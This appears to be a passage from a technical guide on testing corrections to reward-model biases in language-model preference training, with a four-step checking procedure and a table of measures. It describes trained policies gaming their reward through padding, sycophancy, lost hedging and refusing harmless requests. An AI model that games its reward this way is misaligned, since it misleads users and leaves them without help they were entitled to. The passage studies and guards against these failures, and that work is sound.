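It is harder to tell whether the penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' training runs had the wrong target or was too strong. Neither of their two penalties improved accuracy on TriviaQA, which suggests a wrong target. But even the weaker one, λ = 4, was very strong for those runs. Testing λ = 0.5 or 1 would show whether a mild penalty could have reduced padding without losing facts.

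Testing a coarse set of fractions can miss a narrow range that works, and a small fraction may have an effect too small to measure. Under GRPO, halving λ may reduce the effect by much less than half, because dividing by the spread of rewards can cancel part of the change. A fraction that improves correctness may still increase another bias, so each run needs the full set of measurements.

### A checking procedure

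Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a correction on at least two reference policies, using Best-of-N or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. A full check, which also measures refusals and tests the correction at partial strengths, has four steps.

1. Choose two starting models whose longer answers contain different things. One might mostly add padding, for example, and the other qualifications or worked steps.
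2. For each model, train one policy on the original reward and others on the corrected reward at several strengths. Keep the prompts, the number of steps and β the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Test all the policies, and the starting models, on prompts that played no part in fitting the correction.
4. Compare each corrected policy with the policy trained on the original reward, so that the effects of preference training itself don't count for or against the correction.

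| Measure | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average and spread for each type of prompt, and the share of answers cut off | A penalty that barely affects some prompts and strips others |
| Confidence | Stated probability against accuracy, and hedges on right and wrong answers | Lost warnings, or doubt that no longer tracks errors |
| Refusals | Share of harmless requests refused, and of answerable questions left unanswered | Savings made by declining to help |
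| Sycophancy | Agreement with false beliefs, and correct answers abandoned when challenged | Pressure that has moved to pleasing the user |
| Correctness | Answers in the model's own words, multiple-choice answers, and hard problems with a larger token limit | Lost facts or reasoning cut short |

Best-of-N takes less compute than training, but it only chooses among answers that the starting model already writes. It could hardly have revealed the 68 restatements per response in Li and colleagues' run, because that habit developed over 250 training steps. It is sensible to discard bad corrections using Best-of-N first, then train with the ones that remain.

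Correctness needs separate tests even when the win rate is corrected for length. In Huang and colleagues' DPO experiment with Gemma, training on the original scores raised the length-controlled win rate but lowered the model's average on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 63.7 to 58.9. Training on calibrated scores raised the win rate further and gave a benchmark average of 60.8, which was still below the starting model's. Comparing only the two trained models would have shown an improvement on both measures and hidden this loss.

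The samples must be large enough to detect the effect in question. If refusals rise from 2% to 3%, a test with 1,000 prompts per policy has a standard error of 0.7 points for the difference and could easily miss the increase. Using 4,000 prompts per policy would halve the standard error. But more prompts don't remove the variation between training runs, which made Lamparth and colleagues' estimate of TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty so uncertain.

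The measurements also need to be repeated during training. At the start of Li and colleagues' runs with the threshold, the share of answers that earned the reward was at most 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the difference was about 5 percentage points. The critic still ranked answers as well as before, but the threshold fitted at the start had become too lenient for the answers the policy was now writing.
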